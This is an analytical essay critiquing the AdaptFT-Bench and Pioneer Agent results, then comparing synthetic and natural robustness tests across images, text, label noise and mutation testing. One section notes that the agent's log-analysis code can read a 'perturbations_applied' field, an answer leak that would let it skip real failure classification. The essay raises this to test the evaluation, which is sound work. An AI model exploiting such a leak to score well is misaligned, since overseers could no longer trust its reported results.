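The pipeline releases its log in three stages of roughly 500 entries each. Poisonous examples make up 15% of the first stage, 25% of the second and 40% of the third. At each stage, 70% of the entries are used for training and 30% for testing. The pipeline combines the three test portions into one test set and tests every version of the model on all of it, including the first version, which was trained only on clean data. If the stages are equal in size, about 27% of the test set is poisonous.

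The same program therefore generates both the training and test examples from the same list of perturbations, but a production team may see new kinds of failure next month.

### What the noise rates imply

The default rates run from 10% for ordinary typos down to 0.7% for gibberish and a few others. If $r_i$ is the rate of perturbation $i$ and all the default rates apply independently, the average number of perturbations per question is the sum of the rates:

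$$\sum_{i=1}^{33} r_i = 0.97$$

The share of questions that escape every perturbation is the product of the chances of escaping each one:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{33} (1 - r_i) \approx 0.37$$

About 37% of questions receive no perturbation, 38% receive exactly one and 25% receive two or more. Three of the 33 perturbations only repeat the question, as when a user sends the same message several times, so about 40% of questions keep their original wording.

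These default rates can't apply to all three stages. The seven kinds of noise that Atreja and colleagues call poisonous would together affect about 13% of questions, close to the first stage's 15% but far below the third stage's 40%. The GSM8K log contains 49 jailbreak attempts among 1,328 entries, or 3.7%, compared with a default rate of 1%. Atreja and colleagues must have raised some rates for the later stages, but they list only the defaults.

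They call the resulting traffic realistic, but they cite no log, survey or earlier study for any of the 33 rates. The numbers look like reasonable guesses. A real log can at least show how far such guesses may be off. Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) describe one in *WaLLM*. They ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and studied how 96 people used it.

| Feature of the message | Default rate in AdaptFT-Bench | Share of typed queries in the WhatsApp log |
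|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 16% (typos or phonetic misspellings) | 9% |
| Another language | 2% (part of the message) | 2% |
| Relies on context outside the message | 1.5% | 22% |

The guess about language is close and the guess about spelling is within a factor of two, but queries that depend on context are about 15 times as common in the WhatsApp log as in AdaptFT-Bench. Some of that difference arises because people in a chat refer back to what they have just said. But Eltigani and colleagues found no relevant earlier conversation for 36% of the context-dependent queries. Those make up about 8% of all queries in the log, which is still five times AdaptFT-Bench's rate.

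This log can't serve as a standard for other traffic. Eltigani and colleagues recruited English-speaking users by personal referral in Pakistan, Sudan and African diaspora communities in the United States, and 6% of the users sent 80% of the queries. They don't treat the group as representative. A bank's or a software company's log would probably give different figures, so a single default rate is hard to defend without naming the deployment it is meant to imitate.

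Other benchmark makers have tied their lists more closely to evidence. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) started from large logs of people using AI agents. It combined manual annotation with counts of how often each type of noise occurred, and kept the types that were both common and disruptive to the interaction. This is better evidence that the types matter, but because they were selected for disruption as well as frequency, they are not a simple sample of what users send.

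*AgentRobustBench* takes its perturbation types from bug reports and published studies, but does not try to model how often they occur. It applies every type to every clean task that can take it, which produces 3,522 altered tasks alongside 199 clean ones. In its tests of runtime errors, the first tool call always fails. Readers are unlikely to mistake this 100% failure rate for an estimate of real traffic, but they could more easily misread AdaptFT-Bench's rates that way because those rates look plausible.

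The choice of perturbation types can matter more than their exact rates. In *AgentRobustBench*, noisy wording in requests and tool descriptions lowered accuracy by less than 5%, while runtime errors lowered it by about 30% and misleading information about tools by about 40%. AdaptFT-Bench gives its highest rates to wording errors. Its tasks involve no tools, so those percentages don't apply to it, but a team that used its list of perturbations to test a tool-using agent would put most of its effort into what may be the mildest problem.

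The pipeline also assumes that errors occur independently of each other. Someone typing in a hurry on a phone probably makes spelling, punctuation and capitalisation errors in the same message, while a careful writer makes none. Independent draws spread the errors more evenly. This affects difficulty as well as appearance, because combined faults can be harder than either fault alone. *ToolRobustBench* combined pairs of perturbations at medium strength, and models succeeded on 44.8% of tasks, against 62.1% with only the harder perturbation of each pair. It tested only five pairs, and in a few conditions the combination was easier. Still, a pipeline could get every individual rate right and produce the wrong failure rate by combining perturbations too often or too rarely.

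### Where the agent's lead comes from

The main experiment compares Pioneer Agent with a simpler policy that Atreja and colleagues call naive retraining. At each stage, the agent discards examples it classifies as poisonous, builds training examples from the fixable ones and may train up to two new models. It keeps the old model if a new one scores worse. The naive policy trains one model per stage on everything in the log and always deploys it.

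On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, the agent's model finished at 81.2% and the naive model at 64.7%. The gap depends partly on Atreja and colleagues' assumptions about human reviewers. In the naive baseline, about 30% of failures on noisy inputs get no correction, so the model trains on its own wrong answer. Reviewers also give wrong corrections to about half of the poisonous examples and, by chance, right ones to about 20%. They always correct clean examples properly. At the third stage, where 40% of the log is poisonous, wrong corrections alone affect about 20% of the new entries.

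Atreja and colleagues offer no data on real reviewers to support these percentages. Their definition of a wrong correction is also specific to constructed data, because it includes cases where a reviewer answers the altered question as written. A real customer who asked that question might well have wanted that answer.

The agent finished ahead in all seven scenarios. The next table shows how much of each lead already existed at the first checkpoint, when both policies had trained only on clean data. The other tasks are multiple-choice science (ARC-Challenge), trivia (TriviaQA), writing short Python functions (HumanEval), and summarising news articles (XSum) and chats (SAMSum). The figures are in percentage points, except for the two summarising tasks, which use ROUGE-2, a score based on the word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary.

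| Scenario | Agent's lead after clean training | Agent's final lead | Change in the naive model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 16.5 | −6.9 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2-3B | 8.0 | 20.3 | −5.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 21.3 | 22.6 | +2.9 |
| TriviaQA | 39.5 | 43.0 | −0.9 |
| HumanEval | 14.6 | 17.8 | −1.9 |
| XSum | 28.0 | 36.6 | −4.4 |
| SAMSum | 13.9 | 24.6 | −4.9 |

In five of the seven scenarios, more than half of the final lead existed before any noisy logs entered training. That early lead must come from other differences in the two policies' training, so it can't be evidence about handling production noise in the training data. For GSM8K, Atreja and colleagues attribute the initial gap to slightly better data curation.

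Pioneer reports that naive retraining "degraded performance by as much as 43 points", but that figure is the final gap between the two models on TriviaQA. The naive model's own score there fell by less than one point, from 34.0% to 33.1%, and on ARC-Challenge it improved. Its largest loss was on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, where its score dropped from 71.6% to 62.6% at the first noisy stage, then rose to 63.3% and 64.7% even as the poisonous share grew.

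Going back to the previous model after a bad result also guarantees that the agent's curve never falls. Atreja and colleagues say so, but Pioneer's launch announcement presents "monotonic improvement across all scenarios" as a finding. Rollback is sensible and a real team would use it, so the naive baseline should probably have had it too. If the naive policy had kept its best GSM8K model, it would have finished at 71.6%, and the agent's lead would have been 9.6 points instead of 16.5.

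The guarantee also seems to require the agent to choose its models on the same test set used for the reported scores, because choosing them on other data could not ensure that this curve never falls. Choosing this way inflates the reported scores (the winner's curse), but with at most two new models per stage, the inflation is likely to be small compared with a 16-point lead.

The scores are hard to interpret as success rates. In a separate experiment, Pioneer Agent trained the same Llama model on TriviaQA from scratch and reached at most 48.6% on ordinary questions. Atreja and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to facts that such a small model doesn't know. On AdaptFT-Bench's noisy version, the model reached 76.1%, although noise would be expected to make the questions harder. The researchers warn against comparing the two results because the test sets differ, and say that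 AdaptFT-Bench measures the trend under noise and the gap to naive retraining. They don't explain why the noisy test produced the higher score.

### The same comparison with perfect labels

Another experiment on GSM8K removes the assumptions about reviewers by giving every example, including the poisonous ones, a perfect correction. The policies therefore differ only in which examples they train on. The experiment also adds a policy that ignores the log and trains only on clean benchmark questions. The test has 572 questions, of which about 325 are noisy.

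| Training policy | All questions | Noisy questions | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.6% | 49.4% | 66.3% |
| Everything in the log, 40% poisonous | 64.4% | 55.1% | 76.9% |
| Everything in the log, 60% poisonous | 64.3% | 56.0% | 75.2% |
| Log plus random clean examples | 68.5% | 58.6% | 81.7% |
| Clean questions only | 71.2% | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| Pioneer Agent | 72.2% | 61.7% | 86.2% |

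The agent beats training on the whole log by 7.8 points, but clean-only training gets 6.8 of those points without any agent. The remaining one-point lead is about six questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so that lead could easily be chance.

Atreja and colleagues suggest that selected noisy examples made the agent's model more robust than clean data alone could. If so, the model should have done better on noisy questions, but it was slightly behind on those, by about three questions, and its lead came entirely from the clean ones. The experiment gives some reason to think that the agent chose better training data for ordinary maths problems, but almost none to think that it learned more about noise.

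The naive policy of training on everything in this log did worse than ignoring the log, even with every answer corrected, and adding random clean examples recovered only part of the lost performance. That supports filtering a log before training on it, at least for this model and this mixture of noise. Fastino has released the pipeline, so other developers can rerun the synthetic scenarios with different rates and check whether the policies still rank in the same order. They would learn more from this than from another run at the defaults.

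### An answer in the log's metadata

Atreja and colleagues include a sample of the code that the agent uses to examine a log. The code fetches up to 10,000 failed entries with their metadata, groups them by a field called "perturbations_applied", and prints the number of failures of each type. The agent sees that summary, while the program saves the full entries for training.

A real log would not have this field. An agent that could read the field could skip much of the hardest part of the job, working out what a set of failures has in common. It could also separate false premises from typos without reading the questions.

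The sample doesn't show that this happened in the scored runs. Atreja and colleagues say that in production mode the agent classifies failures itself, by judging whether the original intention and answer are recoverable. They report no comparison with and without the field. Deleting the field and repeating the seven scenarios would show whether it affected the scored runs, and would be fairly cheap, since they put the cost of a full three-stage run on GSM8K at between $26 and $33.

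### Two deployments of public test data

Atreja and colleagues also ran two case studies to check that the system works under what they call authentic deployment conditions. In both, Fastino's platform served a small model called GLiNER2, collected its predictions and passed the failures to the agent. No program altered the inputs, but they came from public datasets rather than from people using the platform. CLINC150 consists of requests to a virtual assistant, and the model had to choose the right intention from 30 options. CoNLL-2003 consists of news text in which the model had to mark and classify names.

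The paper describes the scoring in two ways. In the case studies, it says a program compares predictions with the dataset's labels, using exact match for CLINC150 and F1 for CoNLL-2003. F1 combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of real names that the model finds. Elsewhere, the paper says the logs contain a grading model's verdicts, with human corrections where available. The published CLINC150 pass rate is an exact-match figure, so at least that case study seems to have used the dataset's own labels, as an ordinary benchmark does.

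Pioneer summarises the result as an improvement in intent classification from 84.9% to 99.3%, but these percentages have different denominators. The original model passed 2,546 of 2,999 requests (84.9%). The new model then correctly answered 450 of the 453 requests that the original had failed (99.3%).

Scoring both models out of the same 2,999 requests might not change the headline result much. Atreja and colleagues rechecked 198 of the 2,546 requests that the original model had passed, and the new model got 197 right. If that rate held for all 2,546, the new model would pass about 99.5% of the 2,999. But with only 198 rechecked, the true rate of new errors could be nearly 3%, or about 70 requests.

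A more serious problem is that the agent's 1,254 training examples included corrected versions of the failures that made up the test. The 99.3% score shows that the model learned its corrections without forgetting much else, but not how it would handle new requests, even from the same dataset. In its launch announcement, Pioneer nevertheless reports "99.3% accuracy on intent classification" and says that such results match or exceed those of models over 500 times larger.

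The agent then added 17 examples aimed at the remaining errors, and the score fell to 98.5%, a drop of about four questions. Atreja and colleagues attribute the drop to interference from the extra data and describe the return to the earlier model as disciplined restraint. Since retraining alone can change a few answers, one run isn't enough to show whether the new examples did any harm.

The model initially did much worse on CoNLL-2003, passing only 9.3% of 3,020 inputs with an F1 of 0.345. The agent added training examples, switched to a larger version of the model and raised the confidence threshold for marking a name from the usual 0.5 to 0.99. F1 rose to 0.810, and the number of failed inputs fell from 2,740 to 821.

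Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from one platform and one evaluation method, and they leave open whether it carries over to other logging systems or data. They tested only a few families of small models. They also point out that repairing a deployed model this way depends on reliable verdicts from people or a grading model, so a company without systematic quality checks can't use the method directly. Even small setup mistakes can matter. In one run, accuracy fell to 11% because the agent left out a required system prompt during evaluation.

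The two cases were limited as deployments, but they revealed problems that nobody would have predicted from the list of perturbations. Many of the CLINC150 failures came from overlapping labels. The model confused "change language" with "translate" 25 times in each direction. It also sent 39 of 40 misclassified questions about flight status to the general "time" category, apparently because they began with "how long". The nearest item on AdaptFT-Bench's list is a "decision-boundary probe", a deliberately borderline input, but someone has to know which boundaries are weak before writing one.

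On CoNLL-2003, the model's main problem was that it marked too many names. It produced 11,367 false positives and 1,890 false negatives, a ratio of about six to one. It found names in passages that had none and gave several labels to the same words. Adding typos to the news text could have raised the error count, but the model made these errors on clean sentences. In the earlier error formula, they belong to the error rate on clean inputs, which adjusting the noise rates cannot correct.

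Two other problems were unrelated to the quality of the model's predictions. One attempt to retrain the name finder used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The platform returned repeated server errors when it tried to run the result, so the agent had to switch to full retraining. In CLINC150, one of the three failures that survived retraining was the request "tell me about today weather". The dataset wrongly labels it as a question about how long a replacement bank card takes to arrive, and the model was marked wrong for not matching that label.

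## Perturbed inputs compared with naturally difficult inputs

Testing a chatbot on typos generated by a program can show that it handles those typos, but not that it handles the ones customers make. Researchers have to test the same models on both artificial and natural difficulties to find out whether success on the first implies success on the second. The first large-scale tests of this kind used images.

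### Images and the accuracy baseline

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. In the synthetic conditions, programs blurred the pictures, added noise or fog, or made tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. The natural conditions used unaltered pictures, such as those in ObjectNet and in ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' new version of the ImageNet test set.

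A good classifier tends to do well on all of these, which makes robustness hard to separate from ordinary accuracy. Suppose one model drops from 80% on ImageNet to 75% on a new set, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but it loses 14 points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a line through the results of 78 conventionally trained models. For a model with ImageNet accuracy $x$, the line gives the expected accuracy on the new set, $\beta(x)$. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

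$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f))$$

If models with 80% on ImageNet normally get 68% on the new set, one that gets 75% has an effective robustness of 7 points.

The line fitted ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2$ of 1.00) and ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95). Ordinary ImageNet accuracy therefore ranked models well on new photographs, and a robustness test is only useful for ranking if it adds information beyond that accuracy. The synthetic tests added very little. Among models trained to be robust or trained on extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. For deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural results better than others, but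 training on them still gave no substantial effective robustness on the new datasets.

A model can also have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. On a test of small changes between video frames, networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet ResNet-50 networks trained this way were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without that training.

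### Why another team found that synthetic training helps

Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) reported a more hopeful result in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A standard ResNet-50 got 63.9% of them wrong. Training it on two kinds of synthetically altered images reduced this to 53.2%. Its error on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects barely changed (from 7.9% to 8.0%), so better ordinary accuracy can't explain the gain.

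They also gathered 1,000 photographs that really were blurry, which allows a direct comparison with simulated blur. The same training cut the average error on simulated blur from 65% to 45%, and the error on real blur from 58.7% to 51.7%. The improvement carried over, but at about a third of the size. Rankings carried over much better. For nine of the ten networks tested, the rank correlation between simulated and real blur is about 0.95. (The tenth network's published average for simulated blur doesn't match its four component scores.)

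Training on synthetically altered images did almost nothing to help with other natural changes. Classifiers trained on North American shopfronts misclassified 27.2% of North American images and 56.7% of French ones. Training on images altered in various ways gave French error rates between 55.4% and 59.3%. French shops have different architecture, and distorting the texture of North American images doesn't teach a network about that difference.

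The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues applied their own measure to ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the combination of training methods that Basart and colleagues recommend. The teams differ mainly in which natural change they emphasised. ImageNetV2 contains the same sort of photographs as ImageNet, so there is no particular damage for a blur or noise test to mimic. The paintings and embroideries in ImageNet-R differ from photographs in texture and fine local detail, the same features that the altered training images scramble. Taori and colleagues also averaged many corruptions into one score, whereas the blur experiment compared synthetic blur with real blur. A synthetic test seems informative when it disturbs the same image features as the natural problem.

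### Image tests that have become familiar

Both studies used models trained mainly on curated photographs. Later models learned from huge collections of web images, and *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this has changed what the older tests measure. ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted ImageNet pictures, was meant to test how a model handles damage it has never seen. But the web is full of blurry, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so a web-trained model has seen that damage many times. Scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off, and a high score may reflect exposure to such pictures rather than a general ability to cope with something new.

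Their replacement uses six distortions chosen because they hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The scores of nine web-trained models had a standard deviation of about 27 points on this test, compared with an average of about 10 on other tests of this type. The wider spread makes it easier to tell models apart, but the failures the test finds can't be presented as typical, since few users will ever upload such a mosaic.

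*LAION-C* doesn't remeasure the correlation between synthetic and natural robustness, so it can't show whether that relationship has become stronger or weaker. Some evidence suggests that a gap between the two remains. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models did well on datasets with controlled changes but were often less effective on real-world datasets, which contain several natural changes that may go unnoticed. There is little image evidence for 2026 models. Even the newest general-purpose models in *LAION-C*, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old.

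### The same questions, typed and spoken

*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) provides the cleanest comparison for text. It compares artificial and natural errors in the same 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages. For artificial typos, a program replaced a letter in a quarter of the words with one from a neighbouring key. For natural typos, three people retyped the questions without being able to see what they were typing. For artificial speech errors, a synthetic voice read the questions to a speech recogniser; for natural ones, three people did.

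The table shows the average loss for four question-answering models. F1 here measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Source of errors | Word error rate, made | Word error rate, natural | F1 points lost, made | F1 points lost, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 23.9% | 7.4% | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Speech recognition | 16.6% | 30.7% | 5.3 | 13.9 |

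The synthetic typos overstated the harm more than fourfold, while the synthetic speech errors understated it more than twofold. Synthetic tests are therefore not consistently too hard or too easy.

Much of the difference comes from the number of wrong words. If the loss grows in proportion to that number, artificial typos at the natural rate would have lowered the score by about 3.4 points, close to the actual 2.4. The same adjustment raises the speech estimate to about 9.8 points, still well below the actual 13.9. The remaining gap probably reflects the kind of error. The synthetic voice spoke clearly in the accent for which the recogniser was optimised, whereas real speakers had various accents and the recogniser sometimes turned their questions into nonsense.

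Despite this, the four models ranked in the same order under every type of error, artificial or natural. RoBERTa always came out ahead of BERT, although the two were the best models on clean questions and practically tied there. The study covered only four models, all now very old, but on this evidence the artificial errors were good enough for choosing a model and useless for estimating how much worse it would do with real users.

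Ravichander and colleagues also tested rewording, using translation. Translating English questions into German and back lowered performance by an average of 4.6 points, and machine-translating professional translators' German versions back into English lowered it by 4.1. The two results are close, but the match holds only for German. Performance fell much more sharply on questions translated from Thai and Arabic, so a company that used only German to simulate its foreign customers would badly underestimate the drop for speakers of those languages.

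Even the natural typos are a little artificial, because annotators made them by retyping text without seeing what they typed. People who can see what they type correct many of their mistakes, so this method may produce more typos than real messages contain. It also leaves out misspellings by people who don't know how to spell a word, because the annotators had the correct spelling in front of them.

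### Realistic typos at unrealistic rates

Newer typo generators produce errors that look more human. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built one that uses each language's keyboard layout, favours longer words and swaps adjacent letters only when different hands type them. On average, human judges found 10.0 of 15 English sentences with its typos natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 for a simpler program. The new generator scored higher in 11 of 12 languages, all but Arabic.

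Language models also performed better on text with these typos than on text with the simpler ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training text contained similar mistakes. As in the older typing results, crude typos made models look more fragile than they are. But although the individual typos look natural, the main experiments put them in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words, and hardly any real message has typos at the higher rates.

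Using real writers' errors doesn't solve this problem. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) introduced WikiTypo, a dictionary of misspellings that people made on Wikipedia and editors later corrected. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) used it to alter maths problems for six open models. Accuracy fell by about 8 points, more than with random punctuation or with computer-generated typos in important words.

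One of their printed examples suggests why this appears to contradict the earlier finding that natural typos do less harm. In a problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, roughly two words in five are wrong. "She eats three" has become "The eats three", and the model concluded that the ducks ate the eggs. People have made each of these misspellings, but nobody made them all in one message, and together they remove information needed to answer the question. Ravichander and colleagues had already classed typos of this sort as synthetic, because a program applies them outside the context in which people made them.

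The same distinction appeared in early work on machine translation. According to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), Belinkov and Bisk found in 2018 that purely synthetic misspellings harmed translation more than hybrid ones, which combine human errors with automatic insertion.

### When several difficulties occur together

Real messages often contain more than one problem. In a survey for *NLPerturbator* (2024), a study of models that write code, 45 of 52 practitioners said that several kinds of variation can occur in the same prompt. Most also considered 18 of the 25 proposed kinds realistic. Support ranged from 96% for swapping in a synonym to 50% for repeating a word. These answers are opinions about what can happen, so they help benchmark makers discard implausible perturbations but don't show how often each kind occurs.

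Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, measured one such combination. They rewrote questions as if speakers of eight other languages had written them in English, added typos and tested four models, including GPT-5.2. The next table gives the losses on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at the highest typo rate.

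| Model | Typos only | Second-language English only | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9 | 15.3 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.1 | 20.6 | 39.7 | 26.9 |

For GPT-5.2, the combined loss is nearly the sum of the two separate losses. Liu and colleagues report a much larger overlap in their text, but their published accuracies don't support it. For the small Llama model, the losses overlap heavily, probably because it already missed many of the questions that typos would have made it miss. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations scored by another model, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's combined loss is larger than the sum. As with the tool-using agents in *ToolRobustBench*, testing each problem separately doesn't reveal the combined failure rate.

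The task also affects which problem is worse. On MMLU, second-language English lowered GPT-5.2's score about three times as much as typos did, but on a test of following exact instructions, typos lowered it by 25.5 points and second-language English by 14.1.

None of these losses is an estimate of what real second-language speakers experience. Liu and colleagues simulated only beginners' English, partly to make the effect as large as possible, and their highest typo rate was 70%. They compared clean text with generated text, not with messages from real learners. Their results are good evidence that tests on clean text miss some losses and that combinations need testing, but weak evidence of how large the losses are for real speakers.

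### Real edits and the effect of selection

Natural material can also exaggerate failure rates, depending on how researchers choose it. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced passages in reading tests with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history. People had made all the edits, which included corrections, added detail and vandalism. On the first full test sets, the scores of older reading models such as BERT fell by at most about 1.5%.

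Wu and colleagues then searched for edits that had made those older models fail and tested newer models on them. GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on one set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on another. This shows that models of very different design share some weaknesses. The size of these drops is a poor guide to how often edits cause failures, because the search had removed most of the harmless edits.

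Using real edits also makes the labels somewhat less certain. When people checked 210 edited passages on which at least one older model had newly failed, they judged 86% of them valid. In the rest, a reader couldn't reliably find the expected answer either. The pipeline had kept a question whenever its old answer still appeared somewhere in the new text, which doesn't guarantee that the answer is still right.

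The most encouraging result for synthetic data comes from Wu and colleagues, who retrained several of the older models on passages altered by 13 simple programs. This generally improved the models' performance on real edits, in some cases more than training on real edits did. Belinkov and Bisk had not found such a benefit in translation, and here the gain shrank in larger models, so it may not extend to current ones. Still, as with blurred and painted images, training on artificially difficult inputs can reduce natural failures even when testing on such inputs is a poor guide to how often those failures occur.

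### Random label errors and human mistakes

Pipelines corrupt labels as well as inputs. AdaptFT-Bench flips some labels and gives simulated reviewers fixed error rates, whereas real reviewers make more mistakes on some items than on others.

Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, compared random label errors with real ones in image training sets. They added wrongly labelled pictures from web searches to some sets at controlled rates, and changed labels at random in others. At the same error rate, networks trained with the web errors did much better. A random change may label a lorry "ladybird", but a picture that a search engine wrongly returns for that word often shows another red insect, or at least a leaf, so the network can still learn something relevant from it.

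Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, had crowd workers relabel the training pictures in two standard image sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, to create the sets known as CIFAR-N. The workers' mistakes depended on the individual picture as well as its category. This is unsurprising, since a small, dark picture of a cat seen from behind may fool several people in the same way, while hardly anyone mislabels a clear photograph of a cat.

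This clustering matters because random label flips at the same overall error rate put far fewer errors in the ambiguous conversations. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 of the router shop's conversations, of which 900 are clear and 100 are ambiguous. They mislabel 1% of the clear ones and 41% of the ambiguous ones, for a total of 50 errors, or 5%. A pipeline that flips 5% of labels at random would also produce about 50 errors, but only about five would be in ambiguous conversations. A model trained on the pipeline's data would therefore get correct labels for about 95% of the ambiguous conversations, compared with 59% for a model trained on the reviewers' data.

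Checking the labels also removes fewer errors when the errors are clustered than when they are random. If three reviewers make independent random errors 5% of the time, a majority vote reduces the error rate to about 0.7%. With the clustered errors, the rate falls only to about 3.7%, because the vote is still wrong on more than a third of the ambiguous conversations. If the reviewers share the same misunderstanding, voting helps even less. A developer who tested a label-cleaning method on randomly flipped labels could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

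### What each kind of made difficulty can support

The entries below apply the four claims to these comparisons. "Untested" means the studies discussed here compared perturbed inputs only with clean data.

| Made difficulty | Which model is better | Whether failures become more or less common | How often they occur | Which kinds exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blur | Yes, for real blur | Direction yes, size no | No | Yes |
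| Many image corruptions averaged | Little beyond ordinary accuracy | Sometimes, if the natural change affects texture | No | Some of them |
| Typos | Yes, in one small comparison | Probably, after training on altered text | Roughly, if the error rate matches | Yes |
| Synthetic speech | Yes, in one small comparison | Untested | No, it understated the loss | Partly, as it misses many accents |
| Second-language English with typos | Untested | Untested | No | Plausible |
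| Random label flips | Not safely | Not safely | No | Only that some labels are wrong |

Perturbations usually support the first two claims if their mechanism is similar to that of the natural problem. Tests with simulated blur ranked networks correctly, although they exaggerated the benefit of training, and tests with artificial typos ranked question-answering models correctly at three times the natural error rate. For the claim about frequency, the strength of the perturbations and the way problems occur together must also be realistic.

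Developers can meet those two conditions for typos with fairly little work. The router shop could mark the typing errors in a few hundred customers' messages, without judging any of the chatbot's replies. Its program could then copy the whole pattern of errors from one message onto one clean question, instead of drawing each error independently. The shop could check these altered questions by comparing the chatbot's accuracy on them with its accuracy on a smaller set of real misspelt messages that people have labelled.

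## Injected faults compared with real faults in software and data systems

An injected fault is a defect that someone deliberately places in a program, a dataset or a running system so that its cause is known. Software engineers began injecting faults long before anyone built chatbots. They wanted to estimate how many real bugs a set of tests would catch, but nobody knows which bugs a program still contains. Software projects also keep records of the real bugs that developers found and fixed, so researchers can compare injected and real faults in the same program. Makers of AI benchmarks can seldom make this comparison.

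### How mutation testing works

Suppose the router shop charges 5 for delivery but nothing on orders of 50 or more. The rule takes two lines of code:

```
if order_total >= 50: shipping = 0
else: shipping = 5
```

A mutation testing tool makes small changes to code like this, one at a time. Engineers call each altered copy a mutant. One mutant might have `>` in place of `>=`, another might have `<`, a third might charge 1 instead of 0, and a fourth might charge 0 instead of 5. The tool runs the shop's tests on every mutant, and a test catches a mutant if it passes on the original code but fails on the mutant. If the shop tests only orders of 20 and 80, its tests catch three of the four mutants, for a mutation score of 75%. The mutant with `>` survives because it behaves differently from the original only when an order comes to exactly 50. Adding a test for that case raises the score to 100%.

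The new test may also catch bugs that look nothing like the mutant. Suppose a programmer later changes how the shop adds up prices, and a rounding error turns a total of 50.00 into 49.99. The comparison sign is still correct, but the test fails because the customer now pays for delivery. A real fault is coupled to a mutant if tests that detect the mutant also detect the fault. If the shop should have charged for delivery by weight instead of price, that mistake isn't coupled to any of the four mutants, because every test would check the code against the wrong rule.

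### How many real faults have a coupled mutant

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs, using 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared two versions of the developers' tests that differed only in the test that exposed the fault. They counted the fault as coupled to a mutant if that test also caught the mutant and the other tests missed it. By this measure, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant.

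Part of that figure comes from running more code. The bug-exposing test caught extra mutants 94% of the time when it reached lines that no other test had run. When it reached no new lines, it caught extra mutants 59% of the time, and usually only a few.

Just and colleagues examined the 95 uncoupled faults by hand. Better versions of existing mutation rules would have covered 25 of them, for instance by swapping two arguments in a call, and new rules would have covered another seven. They could think of no suitable rule for the other 63. The developers had used the wrong algorithm in 37 of those and had to rewrite or modify it. Others involved code that should not have been there, calls to a similar but wrong method, or numerical errors such as overflow.

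These 63 faults are a direct measurement of missing coverage, and such measurements are rare. The count probably understates the gap, because Just and colleagues started with 1,179 bug fixes and kept only those whose fault they could reproduce with an automated test and separate from other changes. The sample therefore excludes any bug that no automated test can trigger.

Mutation scores worked well for comparing test suites. Just and colleagues used three tools to generate 35,141 further suites. For 194 of the real faults, some of these suites caught the fault and others missed it. In 182 of those cases, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the scores counted only mutants in code that both suites ran.

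They did not treat the mutation score as the rate at which tests catch real bugs, and two earlier studies they describe give reason for caution. Both studies used the same 5,905-line program. Andrews and colleagues found practically no difference between the mutation score and the share of real faults caught, but Namin and Kakarla, using a different mutation tool, found only a weak correlation.

### Why mostly unrealistic mutants can still be useful

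A mutant can be coupled to a real fault without behaving much like it. Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, set a stricter standard, calling a mutant strongly coupled if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault did, for the same reasons. They took 144 faults from the same five programs and produced 32,002 mutants, all in the lines developers had changed to fix those faults.

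Only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to the real fault, even though they were in the right place. Another 20.58% did not compile, 18.31% escaped every test, and 11.39% set off only tests that had nothing to do with the fault. Yet 74 of the 144 faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. (That is 51.4%, although the paper prints 51.03%.)

An engineer who uses mutants to write better tests needs only one that leads to the right test. The others waste computing time and some attention but otherwise do little harm. But the same mutants are a poor sample of the bugs developers write, because nine in ten don't reproduce the real fault's effect on the tests.

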